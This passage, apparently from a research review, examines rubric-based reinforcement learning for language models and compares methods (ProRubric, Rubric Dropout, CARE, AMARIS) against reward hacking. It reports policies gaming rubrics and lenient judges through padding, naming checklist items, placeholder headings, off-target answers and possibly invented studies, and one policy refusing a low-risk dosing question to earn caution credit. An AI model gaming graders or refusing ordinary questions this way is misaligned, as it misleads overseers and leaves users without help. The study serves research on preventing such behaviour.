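Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained scores are averages over three runs, all of which showed the same pattern. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures, so they moved in opposite directions because of the criteria, not a different judge.

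In one HealthBench case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's 10,890-character reply failed both of the physician criteria that apply. The first is to recommend care with suitable urgency, without causing alarm or burying the referral in text. The second is to ask for the missing information that determines whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation. A model trained with ProRubric, the paper's own method, met both in 5,277 characters.

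The case shows what a low appropriateness score can mean for a worried parent. The physician criteria were not part of the training reward, so the case is not evidence that compensation caused the failure.

### Testing the reward before training

When the reward is a weighted sum, two criteria with equal weights add the same expected reward for the same increase in the probability of meeting them, even if one is much harder to meet. For example, correctly judging whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning, while reminding them to drink water takes almost none. If these criteria have equal weights, the policy can gain reward more easily from the reminder. This incentive does not prove what an optimiser will learn.

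The researchers checked the incentive without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a scale of 100 points:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add relevant information that nobody requested | +22.7 |
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Partly meet a criterion | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
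| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

An answer could therefore drop its key advice, name one more item and still get a higher score. Deleting the advice lowers the score by about as much as a paraphrase changes it, so the drop may be mostly noise.

However, the small drop in score after deletion may have explanations other than compensation. A judge that fails to detect the deletion would produce the same result under any aggregation rule. In *MetaRubric*'s deletion test, judges still credited most criteria after the required content was removed. The untrained model may also have already failed some of the relevant criteria, in which case deletion could not lower its score on them.

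The gain from adding information is easier to interpret, and it is three times the gain from naming an item. Much of what a policy learns to add may therefore be correct and relevant, but the user still has to pick out the important advice.

### Controls for length, KL penalty, weights, data and judge

The trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so length is an obvious alternative explanation. The researchers tested this and several other explanations by changing one part of the training at a time:

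| Training with a weighted sum | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Standard | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen at that original length. But models trained on the same criteria with other aggregation rules wrote over 10,000 characters on average and still scored 8 to 10 points higher than this shorter version, so length alone can't explain the difference.

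A strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and removed about two-thirds of the gain in coverage. A weaker penalty reduced coverage without helping appropriateness much.

Changing the weights is the simplest way to protect important criteria. One study tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting items and duplicates a weight of 0, and penalised needless tests, but appropriateness didn't improve. With about 30 criteria per rubric, even a criterion with triple weight can remain a small part of the total.

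The researchers tested whether the data was causing the problem by training the model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each of which had the best rubric score among six samples. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, from 54.1 for the untrained model, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. The medical prompts and rubrics therefore don't inevitably make answers worse. But this control changes more than the reward, because the model copies finished answers instead of learning from its own. Choosing the best of six answers also exploits a rubric's weaknesses much less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does. Imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 12.0 points, whereas training with the weighted sum raised it by 6.9.

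The control for the judge is limited. Appropriateness scores from two other judges also fell after training, but by different amounts. GPT-5.6-luna's score fell from 33.7 to 14.4, while the score from Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge, fell only from 78.0 to 69.8.

These tests replaced only the judge used for evaluation. Every policy learned from Doubao-mini's verdicts, and there are signs that this judge's leniency contributed. On the untrained model's answers, 27.5% of the positively weighted physician criteria were marked as met by Doubao-lite but unmet by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That share rose to 44–46% after training with the weighted sum.

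Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall ratings. The researchers here did not test whether a stronger judge would also keep appropriateness from dropping.

### Grouping criteria that must all hold

ProRubric, short for "protocol-level rubrics", changes the reward by sorting the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a task. In an emergency, these might be ruling out dangerous causes, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it, a rule known as conjunctive grouping:

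- group verdict: s_k = product of c_i over all criteria i in group k
- reward = Σ W_k s_k / Σ W_k

Here c_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i (or, for a negative criterion, avoids the fault it describes) and 0 otherwise. W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k, ignoring minus signs. In practice, the judge reads a description of the whole group and returns a single verdict.

Grouping changes the incentive to improve each criterion. If the policy meets criterion i with probability p_i, and the criteria are independent, then:

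marginal reward for criterion i = (W_k / Σ W) × product of the other probabilities in its group

Suppose a rubric has one group of three criteria, which the policy meets with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. If the reward is the product of these probabilities, the marginal reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for either easy one. If the reward is an equal-weight sum, the marginal reward is one third for each criterion.

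The stronger incentive also makes rewards rarer. An answer meets all three criteria only 16.2% of the time, so in about a quarter of sets of eight sampled answers, none would earn a reward and the model would learn nothing from that set under GRPO. When the researchers merged each rubric's criteria into a single group, all the answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets.

Grouping affects only what the criteria mention, so ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group. If an answer meets the clause's condition, such as delaying urgent care, the group fails regardless of what else the answer contains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the group descriptions and failure clauses once, before training.

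For the car accident question, ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Explaining possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the expected tests | 36 |
| Communicating clearly | 20 |

The emergency group fails if the answer omits advice to seek urgent medical evaluation or presents the situation as non-urgent. But the reward is still a sum across groups, so an answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three earns 174/233, or about 0.75. One that passes everything except the explanation of causes earns only 115/233, or about 0.49. ProRubric therefore limits compensation within a group but still allows it between groups. A veto on the emergency group would reduce the first answer's reward to zero.

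In the edit test, naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum but lowered it by 0.3 when the researchers grouped the same criteria without rewriting them. With ProRubric, it raised the reward by 2.2 points, though the interval includes zero. Recommending a needless test lowered the reward by 1.4 points with grouping alone and by 5.8 with ProRubric. Failure clauses are meant to catch this kind of fault. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.8 and 2.2 points, respectively, so neither version strongly penalizes leaving the decisive point out of an otherwise unchanged answer.

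### How much changing the aggregation helped

The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with different versions of the reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
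| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria conjunctively without changing them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. This is the cleanest test of conjunctive grouping because the full method, which recovered 10.8 points, also improved coverage. Aggregation therefore matters, but neither approach recovered most of the loss.

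The results do not show that all the criteria in a group have to hold. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did implicit aggregation, which gives the original checklist one overall score. None of these versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. A check on the training process also failed to isolate the effect of conjunctive grouping. Groups that were one criterion short of complete improved more often than others, as the formula predicts, but they also did so under the weighted sum.

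Lv and colleagues tested several aggregation rules and found that a soft adjustment beat the plain sum and a hard rule did worst, which is independent evidence that aggregation matters. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, human raters preferred the soft adjustment to the plain sum in 72.9% of the comparisons without a tie. The raters judged how well answers fitted the rubric, not whether they were medically correct, and the experiment did not measure appropriateness separately.

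Lv and colleagues attribute the hard rule's poor result to judge errors, which can also affect conjunctive groups. If the judge correctly recognises each of a group's eight criteria 90% of the time, independently, a perfect answer passes the group only 43% of the time. ProRubric has the judge give one verdict on the whole group, which avoids multiplying the errors, although the judge can still overlook a criterion.

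Some measures of aggregation cannot detect compensation. Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking of answers by the number of criteria each meets. By that standard, an answer that meets four minor criteria should rank above one that meets only the three most important.

Another experiment supports the rival explanation that the rubrics are incomplete. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. With ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. Missing criteria and poor aggregation therefore both seem to contribute, and fixing both helps more than fixing either alone.

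The new criterion had a large weight, equal to the average weight of a ProRubric group, and covered nearly the same things as the physician criteria. It was also more sensitive to length than to serious omissions. The training judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. That figure rose to 81.7% when the researchers added rubric terms, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence.

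### What remains uncertain

ProRubric's appropriateness of 36.8 is still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the original length, because additional material can earn credit in other groups. With an added KL penalty of 0.01, appropriateness was 48.0 and coverage was 30.5.

Under the weighted sum, most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the medical runs, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8 after 300. With ProRubric, it was 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at the end. Stopping either run slightly early would not have prevented most of the loss.

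The effect also depends on the subject. The researchers used four general criteria to compare appropriateness across subjects: answering the main request first, adapting to the user, avoiding redundancy, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows changes from the untrained model, averaged over three runs:

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
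| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

A weighted sum does not always make answers less appropriate, since writing improved under both rewards. In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also combines the criteria into new descriptions, recovered 7.5. The wording of those descriptions may therefore matter more in science than the grouping itself.

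Two judges also disagreed sharply about the science answers when they compared them without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained with the weighted sum in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained model in only 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 pairs and the trained one in 15. The remaining pairs were ties or gave inconsistent results when the order of the answers changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the redundancy when asked about it separately, but in the overall comparison it favoured the more complete answers despite their length. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of the pairs with a clear winner.

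Even in medicine, two judge models gave opposite results when comparing ProRubric with the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two-thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80.2%. MedQA, a medical exam, avoids this disagreement because it has an answer key. The untrained model scored 65.2 there, the weighted-sum model 62.6 and the ProRubric model 65.1. ProRubric thus avoided the weighted-sum model's small loss of accuracy but did not improve on the untrained model.

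DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than clinicians, graded the trained models' answers. The researchers checked its judgments against existing physician labels from HealthBench, where its agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It fell furthest short on criteria about the complexity of responses, scoring 0.45 against 0.57. This gap is particularly concerning here because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to decide whether answers of 10,000 characters gave patients more detail than they needed.

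## Does a rubric stay valid if it never changes?

Anchors can prevent reward hacking over a whole training run only if judging, coverage and aggregation stay sound as the policy changes. A rubric that ranks the starting model's answers correctly may misrank the answers the policy writes 500 steps later, because training has selected those answers for their scores.

### A stable target

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a criterion rewarded the same way at every step is a stable target. Once the policy finds a shortcut that meets the criterion, later updates keep reinforcing it. Many rubrics also share criteria such as "well organised", so one shortcut can earn reward on thousands of prompts. For example, a policy could satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content.

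Under GRPO, this reinforcement stops once every answer in a group uses the shortcut. But nothing then trains the policy out of the habit, and it goes on to exploit whichever criteria still give its answers different scores.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe the accumulation mathematically. In their idealised model of training, each step multiplies an answer's probability by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, the result after T steps is:

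log(p_T(better) / p_T(worse)) = log(p_0(better) / p_0(worse)) + Σ η × (quality gap + error gap)

The quality gap is the true quality of the better answer minus that of the worse one. The error gap is the reward's error on the better answer minus its error on the worse one, so it is negative when the errors favour the worse answer.

In the earlier example, two answers have true quality of 0.6 and 0.5, and flattery earns the worse one an extra 0.2. If the better answer starts out four times as likely and η is 1, the log ratio of their probabilities starts at log 4, or about 1.39, and changes by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 at each step. The worse answer becomes the more likely one at step 14.

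If flattery added only 0.05, the better answer would extend its lead at every step, even if the rubric never changed. Under Li and colleagues' formula, the worse answer wins only if the errors in its favour persistently exceed the true difference in quality. This is a narrower claim than their statement that policies inevitably hack static rubrics. Changing the rubric helps only if the new version's errors stop favouring the worse answer.

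### Two runs with unchanging rubrics

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge from another developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to prompts from HealthBench-Hard (medicine) and ResearchQA (science), which were not in the training data. The reference judge cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every training answer.

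In the medical run, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400–600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The reference score fell more steeply in the science run, where it peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and was 21.5 points lower by step 600.

Constant leniency in a judge can't cause this pattern, because it shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a reference judge that became stricter as the policy's style changed could cause it, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, much of the text consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied structural criteria but added little content. In science, every late answer ran to the maximum length, so some of the fall may come from answers that were cut off before reaching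 the point.

These runs show that a training judge can become less reliable as the policy changes. They are weaker evidence that the rubric's wording goes out of date, because both judges applied the benchmarks' own criteria, which the policy had never trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues also found rising exploitation with GPT-4o-mini, but not with a stronger judge. Yang and colleagues did not repeat their runs with a stronger training judge, so it is unclear how much of the decline a better one would have prevented.

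The training rubrics had also become nearly useless for telling answers apart. During steps 400–600, the training judge gave the medical policy 98% of the available reward on its training prompts, so nearly all the verdicts in a typical group must have been the same. GRPO could learn only from the few differences, some of which were probably the judge's mistakes.

### Varying which criteria count

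Rubric Dropout keeps the text of the rubric fixed but changes which criteria count. At each step, it removes a random fraction f of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the weighted sum from the rest. It is named after dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units in a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

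Any criterion dropped from the rubric must be dropped for every answer in a GRPO group. In the condolence-note example, the criteria were "Death" (weight 3), "Detail" (2), "Help" (2) and "Length" (1), and the four notes earned 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.625. If "Death" is dropped for the whole group, the rewards become 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, so note D ties for the best score even though it never acknowledges the death. This produces a bad update, but all four notes are scored by the same standard, and "Death" still counts in three steps out of four.

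Now suppose each note loses a different criterion. If B happens to lose "Detail", C loses "Help" and D loses "Death", each of the three loses a criterion it failed. The rewards are then 1, 1, 0.83 and 1, and depend mainly on which criterion each note lost. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using a random seed based on the prompt and the training step to choose the criteria, so every answer in the group gets the same selection, or mask.

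Dropout does not change which answers the reward favours on average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer's expected advantage is 1 − f times its advantage under the full rubric, and that common factor has no effect after the division. What changes is the noise:

variance of answer i's advantage = f(1 − f) × Σ w_k² δ_k,i²

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and δ_k,i is the verdict the answer received on that criterion minus the group's average verdict. The formula assumes that each criterion drops out independently of the others.

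With a dropout rate of 50%, two answers that are each 4 points above their group's average can have the same average advantage but different amounts of noise. If the first owes its whole lead to one criterion, its advantage is 4 on half the steps and 0 on the others, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the second leads by half a point on each of eight criteria, its advantage also averages 2, but its standard deviation is only about 0.7. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that the extra noise slows learning from single-criterion shortcuts more than learning from broad improvements. This would also explain why dropout might slow hacking without stopping it, since a shortcut still earns a positive reward on average.

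A shortcut can survive the random dropping of criteria if several of them require nearly the same thing. One medical rubric concerns the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria cover the upper age limit. The first requires stating it, the second requires explaining it, and the third requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit". If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. If exactly 8 of the 16 are dropped at random, the chance is 10%.

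Block dropout groups such criteria in advance and drops each group as a unit, so all three disappear about 50% of the time. The method converts each criterion into a numerical representation of its meaning and links pairs whose similarity is at least 0.62. Criteria connected by these links form a block, but they stay separate if the block would be too large.

### How much dropout slowed the decline

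The table gives the reference judge's average score over steps 400–600, in per cent, for three sizes of policy and three dropout rates:

| Policy | Medicine: none | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: none | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

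Dropout raised the late score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the twelfth. The largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The training judge's score on the training prompts hardly changed, so dropout did not simply slow all learning.

The medical gain did not appear in a second run. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. The first run scored 26.2, 3 points above the 23.2 without dropout, but the second scored 23.1. Two runs with the same settings can therefore differ by about 3 points. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from single runs.

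The same repeated runs also weaken the evidence for block dropout. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size. But the 2.8-point difference comes from comparing only the later runs, where block dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout 23.1. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1. Averaging the two pairs reduces the 2.8-point advantage to about 0.9.

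Dropout had little effect on the best score a policy reached. The 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout. In science, the peak rose from 67.5% to 69.8%, and the score then fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5, so about three-quarters of the decline remained.

Stopping the science run at its peak would have helped much more than dropout. At that point the policy trained without dropout scored 67.5%, 10 points above the late average with dropout. Finding the peak requires a reference judge or a signal that takes less compute, such as the self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed. When Yang and colleagues extended runs to two full passes through the data, policies trained with dropout kept their advantage.

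The improvement came mostly from criteria that require substance. At step 600, the training judge accepted 88.3% of science criteria with dropout and 89.5% without, while the reference judge accepted 53.4% with dropout and 46.0% without. Success on criteria that require a comparison rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. In medicine, context awareness rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, while communication barely changed.

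Removing too many criteria may reduce coverage. In medicine, the late score was 30.1% at a dropout rate of 50%, 27.7% at 60%, and 28.2% with no dropout. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining criteria may no longer describe a good answer, but the difference is smaller than the one between their repeated runs.

Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers currently score differently didn't help either. A version of this approach, called POW3R, scored 27.0% and had the highest rate of over-crediting in the medical experiments. The policy may be learning to game the criteria that get more weight. However, the test used a simplified implementation and only one run.

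### Rewriting the criteria during training

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If no item penalises dangerous drug doses, no random subset of the items will either. Other methods therefore add or edit criteria as the policy changes.

Online Rubrics (Rezaei et al., 2025) compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and writes new criteria based on the differences. *DR Tulu* instead compares all the answers to the same prompt to find criteria that separate them. This suits GRPO, because a criterion on which the answers differ always gives the policy a learning signal. But the answers may differ in style, and rewarding that difference may not improve them.

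Li and colleagues see three weaknesses in these methods. Comparing arbitrary answers can produce criteria that have little to do with quality. Without a good answer for comparison, a judge may miss a new trick or mistake an honest answer for one. Finally, both methods add criteria without properly rewriting faulty ones, so the rubric grows and its items can conflict.

CARE, short for Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution, adds a reference answer to the comparison. Its "anchor" is this answer, not a criterion. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers before training with each prompt's rubric in view, and the researchers kept about 9,000 that two other models both accepted. At each training step, CARE revises a prompt's rubric as follows:

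1. It selects the policy's highest-scoring answer, since errors at the top of the scale do the most harm.
2. A judge compares this answer with the reference answer on every criterion that the policy's answer met.
3. If the policy met a criterion through a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick. Breaking an added rule sets the whole reward to zero.
4. If the judge finds no loophole, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a new or sharper criterion.

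In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy wrote Python code. The reference answer showed which kind of script the user meant, and the judge added a rule excluding programming scripts.

In another case, the prompt was about how music affects plant growth. The original criterion called for detailed examples and specific studies, but the judge accepted a general discussion. The revised version requires at least two named studies. This is more precise, but it can be exploited in a new way, because a policy could invent two studies and a judge that can't look them up might accept them.

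CARE edits rubrics at every step, but a revised rubric takes effect only when its prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. Over a 300-step run, the policy therefore trains on about three versions of each rubric.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with static rubrics, with Online Rubrics and with several versions of CARE. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard 2.0, a general chat benchmark, and on two tests of instruction following. For FollowBench, the score is HSR.

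| Training method | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Static rubrics with two general rules against hacking | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Online Rubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 | 61.1 |
| CARE, loophole repair only | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| CARE, loophole repair without the veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| CARE, loophole repair without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
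| CARE, quality differences only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Full CARE did best on all three benchmarks. Online Rubrics beat static rubrics on the chat benchmark but did worse on both tests of instruction following. The pattern was the same when training began from the instruction-tuned version of the model. Li and colleagues reran Online Rubrics, a competing method, themselves, so these results may understate what it can do. Still, the results don't support the idea that every adaptive rubric beats a static one.

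Rewriting a rubric badly can be worse than leaving it unchanged. The run without reference answers scored 3.8 points below static rubrics on InFoBench. When Li and colleagues had two frontier models review the judge's decisions about loopholes, both models agreed with 95.2% of the decisions made with a reference answer but only 65.3% of those made without one. A mistaken rule does harm because it gives good answers a reward of zero.

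With reference answers in place, the veto improved all three scores, which supports using one when the judge can identify violations reliably.

CARE also appeared to delay the decline. Li and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the policy's answers with the GPT-4.1 reference answers throughout training. With static rubrics, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding the two general rules delayed the fall until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate reached 47% at step 300 and was still rising, and three further runs all improved from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. A run of 300 steps is too short to show whether CARE prevents the decline or only delays it further. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the reference score didn't peak until about step 240.

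Some of CARE's advantage may come from the reference answers rather than from changing the rubric during training. Gunjal and colleagues found that giving a judge a reference answer helped considerably even when nothing changed during training. A fair control would use the same GPT-4.1 answers to improve the rubrics once, before training, as Zhang and colleagues do with strong answers. Li and colleagues argue that a single revision isn't enough because the policy keeps changing, but they don't test that control.

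### Freezing the rubric that an adaptive run produced

Wu and colleagues came closer to that control with AMARIS, which revises rubrics using a record of the whole training run. A model examines each answer for signs of reward hacking and faults in the rubric, then summarises the findings for the batch. The system retrieves recent summaries and older records of similar problems. Another model then adds, rewords, deletes, merges, splits or reweights criteria, or leaves the rubric unchanged.

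The record is meant to keep the editor from repeating mistakes. In one medical example, a user asks whether to double the next dose of amoxicillin after missing one. The policy refused to answer and told the user to contact a doctor, which earned credit for caution and for recommending a consultation. The stored record showed that an earlier penalty on refusals had led to overly direct answers about dangerous doses, so AMARIS penalised only unexplained refusals of low-risk questions. It also lowered the weight of general safety language and rewarded standard advice with warning signs. The policy's later answer told the user not to double the dose.

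To test whether the rubric needs to change during training, Wu and colleagues compared four versions of a shared rubric. The training data, starting model and training budget were the same for all of them:

| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | InFoBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, kept fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 85.1 | 57.1 |
| Revised without the stored record | 39.1 | 33.9 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
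| Final version from an AMARIS run, kept fixed | 40.9 | 35.5 | 86.3 | 59.9 |
| Revised by AMARIS throughout | 41.2 | 35.5 | 86.7 | 60.3 |

Training a new run with the final version of the shared rubric, unchanged from the start, gave about 86% of the improvement that continuous revision gave, averaged over the study's seven benchmarks. The figure was about 90% when each prompt had its own rubric. Continuous revision of the shared rubric was never more than 0.4 points better than the fixed version, and on six of the seven benchmarks the gap was smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of one trained model.

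Most of the gain therefore came from having a better rubric rather than from changing it during the run. This supports the Rubicon team's practice of revising criteria between runs. It also weakens the stable-target argument, at least over the 400 steps of these experiments, because a fixed rubric taken from a completed adaptive run worked almost as well as one that kept changing. Freezing the rubric doesn't save work the first time, though, because someone must complete the adaptive run to obtain it.

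Wu and colleagues tested only the last saved version of each policy, so we can't tell from the scores whether a policy peaked earlier or how far the training judge's score had moved from a reference judge's. A frozen final rubric could still lose its value in a longer run.

### What a changing rubric costs

A fixed rubric makes training scores comparable over time. If the reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7 under the same criteria and judge, the policy is earning more credit, though some of that credit may be undeserved. Under a changing rubric, a fall in reward may mean worse answers or a stricter standard. CARE's training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, which Li and colleagues partly attribute to prompts returning with revised rubrics. Even an adaptive method therefore needs a fixed rubric for grading test answers, so that developers can compare scores over time. Rubric Dropout avoids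 the problem because its judge grades every criterion at every step, so the developer can still record the full score.

A fixed rubric is also easier to check. Doctors can read and approve medical criteria before training, but their approval doesn't cover versions a model writes later. AMARIS made 3,480 edits over three runs with shared rubrics, or nearly three per update. It stores a reason for each edit, which helps people investigate problems later, but reviewing every edit before it took effect would be a lot of work, and it would be impractical with a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts.

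Revision also requires more computing. CARE lengthened each training step by 41%, from 318 to 449 seconds, not counting the work of writing the reference answers. AMARIS used about 2.7 million tokens per step for analysis and editing, or more than a billion over 400 steps. Because most of this work ran alongside training, it added about 5% to the total time. Waiting for each revision before continuing training would have added 92% and improved most scores by 0.2 points or less.

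The editor can also undo its own changes. Wu and colleagues counted how often AMARIS reversed an earlier change within eight steps by deleting or merging a criterion or substantially changing its weight. Over three runs, there were 118 reversals without the stored record and 75 with it. The record reduced reversals by about a third, but the policy was still trained against a rubric that sometimes changed back and forth.

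Even without reversals, the editor may gradually change what the rubric rewards. In a sample of AMARIS rubrics, the average number of correctness criteria fell from 5.95 in the first 80 steps to 3.85 in the last 80. Safety criteria fell from 4.00 to 2.20, while optional extras, such as offering examples or other perspectives, rose from 1.05 to 6.55. Wu and colleagues interpret this as progress from basic requirements to finer qualities, which makes sense if the policy already met the basic requirements. But if the rubric stops rewarding correctness, training does less to maintain it. The counts also do not show how much weight each kind of criterion carried.

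### A fixed core inside a changing rubric

AMARIS guards against such drift with an anchor set, which contains criteria that the editor can't change. If this set makes training more stable, as the editor's instructions state, AMARIS would combine the main advantages of both approaches, with a few approved requirements that always apply and other criteria that change as the policy does.

There is no direct evidence that a rubric stays valid if it never changes. Wu and colleagues tested AMARIS without its stored record, with different models, and with less frequent updates, but none of their ablations removes the fixed anchor set. AMARIS's improvement over static rubrics can't be credited to the anchor set, because the static rubrics were fixed as well.

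The missed-dose case shows how little influence a core criterion can have. The anchor, "avoid harmful medical advice", has a weight of 1. The refusal and the helpful answer both satisfy it, so under GRPO it doesn't separate them, and the editable criteria alone determine which answer scores higher. After the revision, those criteria are worth up to 3.3 points. An answer that gave harmful advice would lose the anchor's 1 point but could still collect most of the 3.3.

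A developer who wants to guarantee that harmful advice is never rewarded would have to give the core criteria a veto, or at least a fixed share of the total reward. CARE applied its veto to rules that a model added during training, and neither study tests a veto on criteria that people approved in advance.
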